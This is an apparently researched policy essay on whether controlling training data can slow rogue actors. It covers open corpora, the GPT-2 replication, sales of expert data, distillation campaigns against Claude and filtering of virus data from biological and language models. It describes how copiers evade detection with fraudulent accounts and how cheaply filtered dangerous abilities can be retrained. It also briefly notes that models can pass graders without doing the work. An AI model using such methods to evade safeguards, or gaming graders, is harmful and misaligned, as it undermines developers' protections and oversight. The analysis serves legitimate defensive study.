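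Soofi S had the highest average scores in English and German of the fully open models the researchers compared. It roughly matched open-weight models with 14 to 27 billion parameters, while using only about 3 billion for each token. The researchers withdrew some tests because related questions had leaked into the training data, and a little leakage may remain. Soofi S led the fully open models on four of five programming tests. It lost narrowly, 31.0 to 32.1, on the fifth, which they describe as designed with such leaks in mind.

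Soofi S is too small to count as advanced AI. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, is a stronger case. Nvidia says it has released the training data. About half of the data in the first training phase is web text, some of it rewritten by models. Before post-training, the model scored 79% on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam across many subjects, compared with 69% for Kimi K2. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 82%, compared with 68% for Kimi K2.

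Some of that lead may come from training on questions that resemble the tests. Nvidia had other models write new questions in the style of many public tests, using the tests' training questions as starting points. In a trial on another Nvidia model, this raised the score on a graduate-level science exam from 31% to 42%. Kimi K2 was also nearly a year older. Even with a generous allowance for both, Nvidia's model performs about as well as well-regarded competitors, and Nvidia gives away its training text.

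A developer who uses only openly licensed text has perhaps a tenth as much to work with. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents 8 terabytes of such text, about 2 trillion tokens at four bytes each, and a family of small models called Comma, which beat other models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The Comma model trained on a trillion tokens scored 42% on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro. Guessing on MMLU earns 25%, and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 89%. Most of the gap between the two models presumably reflects differences in model size and length of training.

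A state-backed consortium and the leading maker of AI chips produced the strongest of these results, and both had experienced staff and plenty of computing power. We can therefore learn a lot about the text from their success, but very little about whether a gang or a terrorist group could do the rest of the work.

### Two students copy GPT-2

The first well-known attempt to withhold a language model failed partly because the model's training data was easy to reproduce. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but held back the full version, along with its training data and code, as too risky to release. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, decided to rebuild it.

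OpenAI had explained that it gathered its text by following links from Reddit, a discussion site. *OpenGPT-2*, a post by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the students did the same. They took every link with more than three up-votes, extracted the English text, removed documents that were more than half alike, and dropped anything under 128 tokens. They built the model by modifying code that another research group had published. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied the computing. Their model predicted unseen text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the collections they tried.

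The students argued that OpenAI's policy relied on such models being hard to reproduce, and that the policy had failed if "two masters students, with no prior experience in language modeling" could do the work. They released their model's weights, and OpenAI released its own full model that November.

The students went a step further than the physicists in the Livermore experiment, who stopped at a paper design, and built a working model. They also had a good deal of help: a description of the method, someone else's code and free computing power. Without the free computing power, the project would have cost $50,000, which on RAND's scale is beyond an individual but not a small group.

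The Brown graduate students published their text as OpenWebText, and it stayed in use longer than the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023. Nvidia still included the dataset in the training mixture for Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026.

The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimated that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000. Karpathy trained a model that scored slightly higher on a set of 22 tests in three hours, on eight rented H100 chips, for about $73. GPT-2 is primitive by today's standards, so $73 is not the price of a dangerous model. But the fall in cost applies to the whole budget of a project that withholding data was supposed to stop.

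### What is closing

Website owners have become less willing to let crawlers collect their text since 2019. Many use robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers may visit, to exclude crawlers that collect text for AI. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, they restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, an older Common Crawl corpus, in this way.

Some data owners now charge for access. In 2023, Reddit, the students' starting point, cut off the free archive they had used, and it now sells access to AI companies. The German newspaper collection in Soofi S came from a commercial supplier and covers 193 million articles from 916 archives. Droste and colleagues are allowed to publish statistics about the collection, but not its text.

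Copyright holders have also gone to court. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic settled with the authors that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Public datasets have disappeared too. The hosting site Hugging Face had to take down MATH, a set of competition problems that researchers had used for years to test models, after a copyright notice.

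### Whom the barriers bind

People often object that such measures bind only developers who obey the law, and for text already in circulation they are right. A robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. A lawsuit requires an identifiable defendant who has money and is within a court's reach. A sanctioned state has little to fear from an American copyright judgment. A criminal organisation already breaks more serious laws, and an individual who downloads pirated books for private use will probably go unnoticed. A takedown removes the official copy of a dataset but not the copies people have already made.

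The Anthropic case supports the same conclusion. Anthropic found the books on sites open to everyone. The settlement made it expensive for a large American firm to use them, but it did not make them harder for a rogue actor to find.

New text is harder to collect, partly because paywalls, login pages and services that detect automated visitors block crawlers, even those whose owners are willing to break the law. Getting past these barriers takes skill, and doing it on millions of sites takes money. A state's hackers could do it, and a capable gang might, but most individuals could not.

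Rogue actors would also probably rely on law-abiding collectors. Someone who downloads FineWeb gets only what Common Crawl fetched, and Common Crawl respects robots.txt. Paris points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never visited. If enough sites refuse the crawler, the free corpora will slowly go out of date for everyone.

So far, new data is still being published. Common Crawl's August archive added 0.7 billion new addresses, and in 2026 Nvidia released 173 billion tokens of new program code, gathered from the hosting site GitHub up to September 2025. Journalists have reported that Common Crawl's archives also include paywalled articles from major newspapers. If so, some of the barriers do not keep material out of public archives.

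An out-of-date corpus would hamper a rogue actor less than a company. Textbook chemistry and biology change slowly, and a trained model connected to a search engine can look up recent events. Companies have customers who expect current knowledge, and they have to consider the legal risk of using copyrighted text. Copyright may be justified as a way to pay authors, but it is a poor security measure because it slows rogue actors less than the companies that governments can already supervise.

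### How long the supply lasts

*Will we run out of data* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) is the source of most talk of running out of training data. It estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

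The estimate is two years old, and the totals disclosed since then allow a rough check. According to Nvidia, Meta's Llama models, among the best in 2024, used about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion two years later. At that pace, the amount doubles about every 21 months and would reach 300 trillion around 2032. If the stock is only 100 trillion, training would reach that limit around 2029. This projection rests on only two data points, and the leading closed developers may be well ahead of this trend, so the earlier end of the range remains possible.

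Developers sometimes stop for other reasons. Nvidia cut the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra to 20 trillion tokens because training twice became unstable.

Whenever a shortage comes, it will fall on the leading developers and not on latecomers.

### Text written by models

Developers also add to the supply of text by having models write more. The most common method is to rephrase existing pages. For a newer release of Nemotron-CC, *Nemotron 3 Nano* used a model to rewrite web pages of fairly good quality under five different instructions, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also translated pages from nine languages into English. Droste and colleagues translated English text into German, because good German text is much scarcer.

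Writing 2.1 trillion tokens of rephrased text would cost around $360,000, assuming chips rent for $3 an hour. Droste and colleagues measured about 4,800 tokens a second per chip for a model with roughly 30 billion parameters, and at that speed the work would take about 120,000 chip-hours. Shorter documents would go faster, and newer chips cost more to rent. But a rogue actor would not need to pay for this, because Nvidia has published the rephrased text.

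The measured gains from synthetic text are substantial but narrow. Nvidia had an open-weight Chinese model write factual questions from Wikipedia articles and added them near the end of a training run. The score on a multiple-choice version of a factual test rose from 40% to 50%. A set of synthetic legal exercises raised the average on a legal benchmark from 65% to 75%. In both cases the new text resembled the test, so it is harder to establish a broader improvement. Faults in the method can also go unnoticed at first. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that Nvidia discovered during training that its grader was giving high marks to translated adverts and small talk.

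Every fact in a rewritten page comes from either the original page or the model that rewrote it. Synthetic text therefore makes public knowledge easier to learn and passes on some of the rewriting model's information, a mild form of distillation.

### What a public corpus lacks

Some material is largely out of a crawler's reach, including records of how people use popular chatbots. A company with such a chatbot can see what people ask, which answers they reject and where the model fails. Nobody can download those records, and a newcomer without users cannot create them.

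Most private records are also missing from the web. It holds a great deal of program code, but not most of the code companies write for their own use, and very few emails, medical files or laboratory notebooks. A sanctioned state or a criminal organisation could steal some of these. A stolen notebook on what went wrong in a laboratory might be more useful to a rogue actor interested in weapons than millions of ordinary pages, but the right notebook would be hard to find.

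The largest gap in the public data is probably expert work. People publish the finished proof, program or report and leave out the attempts that failed. Long documents that show the working are especially rare. Droste and colleagues sorted their mathematical documents by length to teach their model to handle long texts. They found two in the group for 128,000 tokens and none in the groups for longer documents. Nvidia gives away a lot of text, but it still hired outside suppliers to help prepare research questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer.

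## Post-training data: copied from rival models or bought

Developers can get expert work that isn't on the public web by paying specialists to produce it, or by copying it from a stronger model that has already learned from specialists. Both methods depend on a company that could refuse, so this is the easiest kind of data to withhold. But companies have withheld it inconsistently. American data firms have sold to Chinese developers, and American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models on a very large scale.

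### What the experts make

Post-training data includes worked answers and ratings, but a growing share consists of practice tasks that a program can mark. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe each task as having an instruction, a simulated workplace in which the model can act, and a grader. In a typical programming task, the workplace is a copy of a software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests to check whether the model has fixed the bug.

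The model learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones, so a task on which every attempt fails is useless. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time and makes 64 attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

so about a quarter of such tasks would teach it nothing in that round. Tasks that the model always solves are equally useless, and a developer might discard one once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A set of tasks therefore wears out as the model improves, and the developer has to go back for harder ones.

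Graders are difficult to get right. Models can pass without doing the work, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the project. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on data companies, mentions that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. Of 138 tasks checked from the set, 59.4% had serious problems.

The work also takes a lot of experts' time, which is expensive. For one set of test tasks, the American data firm Mercor assembled 256 bankers, lawyers and consultants with an average of nearly 13 years' experience (Dagher 2026, *America Must Protect Its Training Data*). If each spent the five to ten days that Dagher mentions, the total was between five and ten years of professional labour, compared with three years for the bomb designed on paper at Livermore. Even so, people in the industry told Barber and Denain that finding experts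 is easier than managing them and checking their work.

### Sellers and prices

More than 35 companies sell practice environments, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American firms have over 75% of the market. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) put each leading developer's spending on prepared data at roughly $1 billion a year. Much of that goes to the experts. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes The Information's reporting in Chinese.

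The first three prices in the table come from Barber and Denain. The last two are what Chinese developers pay, according to Huxiu, converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One practice task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of an ordinary website, for practice | about $20,000 |
| Good replica of a complex office program such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One record of a real user's behaviour (China) | about $150 to $440 |
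| One record of a complete piece of office work (China) | about $1,500 |

A buyer who wants to be the only customer pays four to five times as much.

EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes how Mercor trained an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,928 tasks. On 480 separate tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16% to 27%, though Mercor was testing its own product and the result may overstate the gain. At the prices above, the 1,928 tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million. Training on them might add $4.6 million, if each task uses the $2,400 of computing that Barber and Denain quote. A sanctioned state could pay the total of $5 million or more, but it is well beyond a small group and exceeds the roughly $1 million that RAND allows a criminal organisation for one operation.

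### American firms sell to Chinese developers

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. They found that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC [Chinese] models". They name three companies that provided documents or briefings: Airbnb, DoorDash and the software firm Anysphere. None of the three sells training data, so journalists are a better source for the details of that trade.

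According to EconoTimes, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all labelling, not only expert work. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, named nine data companies in connection with Chinese developers, though its evidence varied by company. It had seen data indicating that Mercor sold programming environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that another American firm, Surge AI, sold environments to Z.ai and to Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, and that these did a lot to improve one model from each.

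Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) estimates the Chinese budget for the most advanced data at one to two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. This is well below the $500 million figure, though both could be right if much of the $500 million pays for simpler labelling.

The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor, criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief rejected the charge that the company was helping those clients copy American models. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win more Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

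Chinese developers may soon depend less on American sellers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Dagher quotes, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry". By September, UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. But some Chinese suppliers deliver poor data. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed down a chain of subcontractors until the workers at the bottom got 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. They labelled the first 5% with care and padded out the rest. Large developers catch such suppliers by training a model with and without each supplier's data, and blacklist them.

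These buyers are all large, lawful companies, and a rogue actor would find it harder to buy data. To check what a supplier sold it, it would need spare computing power and people who could interpret the results. Without them, it would have to rely on suppliers it couldn't check, much as Libya did with its unreliable nuclear suppliers. American sanctions also forbid firms from selling these services to states like North Korea and Iran. A front company could place the order, but data firms have so few customers that an unknown one with a large budget would stand out.

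Stealing the data may be easier. Huxiu mentions a breach at Mercor that exposed 4 terabytes of data and led Meta to suspend its work with the company. As with a model's weights, the owner of expert data can keep others from using it only while the file stays secret.

### How distillation turns answers into training data

Distillation does away with most of the experts, because a stronger model (the teacher) writes the answers. It works like this:

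1. The copier picks a skill, such as fixing bugs, and collects or writes thousands of requests that call for it.
2. It sends the requests to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows any.
3. It throws out the bad answers. In mathematics and programming, software can check the result or run the code. In other subjects another model can do the grading.
4. It pairs each request with its answer and trains its own model (the student) to predict the answer one token at a time.

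In the last step, the student gets a penalty for every token in the teacher's answer:

penalty = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the student gave to that token. If the student gave it 20%, the penalty is 1.61. At 80% it is only 0.22. Training changes the weights so as to lower the total, and the student becomes steadily more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

The teacher model can also score the student model's own attempts or generate new practice tasks for it. The student then learns from those scores and tasks without having to imitate the teacher's wording.

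Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and even the companies that complain of being copied call the technique legitimate. They object to rivals using it on someone else's model against the owner's terms.

### The allegations against Chinese companies

The first detailed account of copying from a rival model was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

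| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tools, programming, data analysis, images |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total, and MiniMax for almost four-fifths. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

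By September Anthropic had counted five distillation campaigns and nearly 200 million exchanges. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) attributes 151 million of those exchanges to Alibaba. The September total may overlap with the earlier one, and better detection could explain part of the rise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says one distillation case involved its strongest models, the Fable or Mythos class.

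American security agencies made the same accusation that month. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies, say that the Chinese government probably knew, and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because the number of answers a company collects doesn't measure how much they improved its model.

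They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its final training run misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation. But the copied data itself was probably cheap. Grok 4, one of the models on the agencies' list, costs $15 per million output tokens according to *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells practice tasks. At that price, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's main saving was the research and expert labour that its American rivals had already paid for.

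Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied a dozen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. It came close to the leading American models when Moonshot released it in the summer of 2026, and the agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts similar claims that American officials had already made in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury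 Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Moonshot has denied the accusation.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Moonshot has the training data and Anthropic has the logs. Watermarks would be evidence that the training data included text from American models, but Moonshot could have collected that text innocently from the public web, which now contains a lot of model-written text.

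Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations, because it competes with the companies and uses the episode to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that much of the reaction was sceptical, and that commentators pointed to accusations about Anthropic's own data collection, such as a case over scraping Reddit. The logs may still be accurate. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. This is fairly good evidence that the companies sent the requests, but much weaker evidence of how much they gained from them.

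### Sixteen million answers against 15 trillion tokens

Anthropic counts exchanges, not tokens, so comparing its figures with a pretraining corpus requires an assumption about the length of an exchange. The agencies write of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests an average of a thousand or a few thousand tokens each. Whole programming tasks are much longer. Mechanize gives about 20,000 tokens for a task in SWE-bench Verified and about 100,000 for the tasks that leading developers were using in 2025, but one exchange may be only one step in such a task.

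total tokens = 16 million × tokens per exchange

| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of a 15-trillion-token corpus | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.2% | $480,000 |
| 20,000 | 320 billion | 2.1% | $4.8 million |
| 100,000 | 1.6 trillion | 10.7% | $24 million |

The first row seems the most likely. At four bytes a token, those 32 billion tokens take up 128 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, whereas the 15 trillion fill three large hard disks. Training on them is cheap too. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, like Kimi K2, the rule of thumb gives

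6 × 32 billion × 32 billion ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations

At 40% of peak speed, this would take a single H100 chip about 4,300 hours, or $13,000 at $3 an hour. The real cost would be higher, because a trillion-parameter model takes many chips to hold in memory. Even the September total of nearly 200 million exchanges would come to about 400 billion tokens at the same length per exchange, or less than 3% of the corpus.

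The copied answers teach the student model to use what it already learned in pretraining, so they can contribute more than their 0.2% share of the tokens suggests.

### How much ability copying transfers

There seems to be no independent numerical estimate of how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Fedasiuk thinks distillation explains less than many people in Washington believe. On this view, copying helped Chinese developers get started on reasoning, but DeepSeek's efficiency gain with R1 came mainly from a change in how it did reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Moonshot worked out on its own how to run many AI agents together. Stopping distillation would therefore slow Chinese progress but not end it.

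Dagher cites research by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that gives copying a larger role. According to this research, Chinese developers collect answers from American models because their own data industry is immature, and doing so saves scarce computing power for other work. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can do serious research and still save a great deal of time by copying.

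A developer could measure how much the copied answers help by training the same pretrained model with and without them and comparing the scores. According to Huxiu, Chinese developers already test the data they buy this way. They may well have done the same for the data they copied, but they have no reason to publish the results.

For a rogue actor, gains in dangerous skills matter more than the average gain. The most worrying allegation concerns Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. If that is right, copying can transfer abilities that a developer tries to keep from the public. But the copy can be trained only on answers that the original model doesn't refuse to give. Copying therefore works better for skills with many innocent uses, such as finding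 software bugs, than for skills such as growing a pathogen, where nearly every useful request looks suspicious.

### What the defences have done

American developers look for unusual patterns across many accounts, share what they find with one another, and check more carefully who their customers are. They also limit what a copier can see. For example, Anthropic has restricted access to Claude's written-out reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model because it contains the intermediate steps that a final answer leaves out. The security agencies go further and advise companies to alter answers subtly when they suspect a copier, so that the data is less useful. A customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it.

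Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, on early evidence, its new methods had cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the company's claim that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is the same range, since a tenfold cut is 90 percent and a hundredfold cut is 99 percent, so it does not corroborate the first figure. Anthropic can also measure only the copying it notices.

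There is little outside evidence. Reuters reported in November 2026 that GLM-5.5, a model from Z.ai, had been delayed. One would expect a delay if a company had been relying on copied answers and could no longer get them, but models also run late for many other reasons, so one late model is weak evidence.

If the reduction is real, it would matter a lot to a company that needs millions of answers. But cutting 200 million exchanges by 99% still leaves 2 million, far more than any small project needs.

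### What the law covers

Copying a model against its owner's terms of use is a breach of contract, and using false accounts to do it may be fraud. In the February case, Anthropic cut off access and asked for government action, but had not announced a lawsuit at the time. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn the answers they receive into training data. Fedasiuk instead wants the government to sanction companies that commit fraud on an industrial scale, and thinks it already has the powers to do so. The House committees also recommended penalties for illicit extraction. The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, introduced in the House in 2026, is aimed at the same problem. It will lapse if the present Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it.

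Dagher finds virtually no law on what expert data American firms may sell to Chinese AI companies, even though Zhipu, for one, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations to which American firms need a licence to export many goods and technologies. A Justice Department programme already restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but it expressly excludes data that does not relate to an individual. Dagher would extend the programme to custom-made training data, ban sales to listed Chinese developers, and make data firms find out who really owns each of their other customers.

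Dagher argues that such a rule could work despite the usual objection that data is too easy to copy. The market has only a few large sellers and a handful of well-known buyers, which in Dagher's view makes it much easier to police than a chatbot with millions of users, and raising the cost is worthwhile even if some data gets through. This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival country's companies, but the rule would do less about rogue actors. A small group would start with datasets that are open to the public, which the proposal exempts, partly because of the free-speech problems the government met in the *Progressive* case.

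### Could a small group do the same?

A small group probably could not repeat what Anthropic describes. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the answers would cost about $480,000 at list prices, which is in the upper part of a small group's budget on RAND's scale. But the group would also have to keep thousands of accounts open while the company looked for them, sort millions of answers, and train a very large model on the result. The companies that Anthropic accuses had professional research staffs and their own computing power. A sanctioned state with good hackers and some chips might manage it, but a gang or terrorist group would first have to hire the researchers.

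Almost anyone with the skill could collect and train on a much smaller set of answers. A thousand answers of 20,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, would cost $300 at the same price. Researchers have used sets of that size to make an existing model reason noticeably better, and defences that look for bulk collection would be unlikely to spot so few requests. But so small a set mostly brings out abilities that the pretrained model already has. It would add little knowledge of weapons, and the teacher model would refuse many of the requests that mattered most.

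Most small groups would have no reason to copy anything, because they can download an open-weight model that a large company has already trained on expert data and perhaps on a rival model's answers.

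## Withholding dangerous data: biology and filtered training sets

If developers left the small part of the data that deals with topics such as dangerous viruses out of an open-weight model's training set, the model would be less useful to someone who downloaded it to plan an attack. This is the best case for data controls, because nobody has to guard the trillions of tokens of ordinary text that anyone can collect. But the protection lasts only if the attacker can't find the missing data elsewhere and train the model on it. In experiments since 2025, researchers have trained the missing material back into models for less than $100 of computing, so the protection depends almost entirely on who can get the data.

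### Five properties and five policies

Hausenloy and colleagues add that data is easy to hide as well as to copy and share, since a dataset fits on a few hard drives and can travel through encrypted channels, while a data centre is a large building. Data is also open to attack. Outsiders can plant harmful text on public pages that developers will later collect, and can sometimes extract training data from a finished model by prompting it.

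Synthetic data makes dangerous data harder to withhold. Before a developer adds safeguards, a model may be able to write the text that a data rule was meant to keep out, and the developer can generate it in-house, where no regulator sees it. A model that never gained the dangerous knowledge could not do this, so the main risk comes from models that the rules don't cover.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose five policies:

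- **Canary tokens.** Whoever produces hazardous text puts a unique random string in it and registers the string with a regulator. The regulator tells developers privately, and they drop any document that contains it.
- **Mandatory filtering.** Developers run automated filters to criteria set by a government safety agency, and auditors check the results.
- **Mandatory reporting.** Above a certain size of project, developers and data sellers disclose their datasets to a government auditor.
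- **Data security.** Developers protect their datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as they protect model weights.
- **Know-your-customer rules.** Data sellers verify and record who is buying large or sensitive datasets, as banks do with account holders.

They would start with canary tokens, then add reporting and customer checks, and require filtering and security only if necessary. That order suits a regulator who wants to learn cheaply what companies are doing, but it addresses rogue actors less well. A terrorist group will not scan its data for tokens or report to an auditor, and a leaked list of tokens would help people find the hazardous pages. Security and customer checks hinder such a group directly, while filtering does so indirectly by changing the models it can download.

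### What the developers of Evo 2 left out

Evo 2 is a DNA model that predicts the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next token. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training the larger version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters and releasing the weights, code and training data. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data.

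A chatbot can refuse a suspicious request. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse any request, so most safeguards have to be outside the model.

To see whether the exclusion had worked, the developers measured the model's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each correct letter. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing gives a perplexity of 4, and perfect prediction gives 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. The developers also compared its scores for altered proteins, from viruses that infect humans, with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked, and found no correlation.

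Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether further training would restore the ability. They trained the smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters, on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on relatives they had held back. When they held back one species and trained on its close relatives, the model's perplexity on that species fell to the level of harmless DNA within 50 training steps. This took 0.72 hours on one H100 chip and cost about $2.

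Withholding a whole genus, the grouping above species, made recovery much harder. In one case 1,000 training steps cut perplexity by about 20%, and in another 2,000 steps made no significant difference. So a rogue actor would need data on fairly close relatives of the virus it cared about.

The researchers also tested how well the model predicted the effects of mutations. After 29 chip-hours of further training, costing about $90, the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to what an unfiltered protein model achieves, but it is still weak, accounting for less than 3% of the variation. Wei and colleagues say that the model's abilities remain limited and are not readily exploitable.

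They argue that some of the knowledge was already in Evo 2, because a simple statistical fit to the model's internal values reached 0.159 without any further training. But the same procedure reached about 0.10 with a text model that had never been trained on DNA, so much of the result must have come from the laboratory measurements used to make the fit.

### A comparison with unfiltered twins

Nobody outside the project has an Evo 2 trained on the excluded viruses, so Wei and colleagues could not say how much of the full ability they had recovered. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, some on a full set of proteins and others with viral proteins removed. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

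Filtering did what it was supposed to do. The filtered models were worse on viral proteins and about as good as their twins on the rest, and the difference grew with size. Going from the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones in predicting viral mutations, against 99% for non-viral ones. (The 36% is rough, with a 95% interval of 13% to 60%.)

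It was also cheap to undo. Training the largest filtered model on the missing proteins until it matched its twin took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 20 chip-hours, which the researchers price at under $80. The rule of thumb for training compute gives the original run as

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

so restoring the ability took about 0.4% as much computing as the original training. Between the two largest sizes, the cost rose roughly in line with the number of parameters. If that continued, the repair would cost about $8,000 for a model a hundred times larger, which is still within an individual's budget on RAND's scale. It rose faster than that between some of the smaller sizes, so $8,000 may be too low.

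One result favours controls on data. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the model got worse mainly on those families, and training on the other families did not make up for the loss. Someone who wants the ability therefore needs the right data, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments may have to control access to that data or to the models.

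These findings have limits. A single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's drop in performance in predicting viral sequences, and it was the only family with a statistically clear drop in predicting mutations. Further training on permitted, non-viral measurements restored some of the performance lost to filtering. The $80 excludes the cost of finding and preparing the data. The researchers thought leaving this out was reasonable because most of the data is already public.

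### Deep Ignorance

Language models are a different case, because the dangerous material is text scattered through the web. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Some saw everything. For the others, the researchers filtered out text related to biological threats:

1. A program looked for words from a list of suspect terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two and passed straight through.
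2. In the strict version, the researchers dropped all the rest. In a milder version, they had a small language model read the flagged documents in the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones, which roughly halved the number they lost in that phase.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. It took 80 H100 chips a day and a half, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 per chip per hour.

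The researchers tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Multiple-choice tests like this are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and filtering did not appear to damage their general knowledge.

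The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner, and some failed even after further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles.

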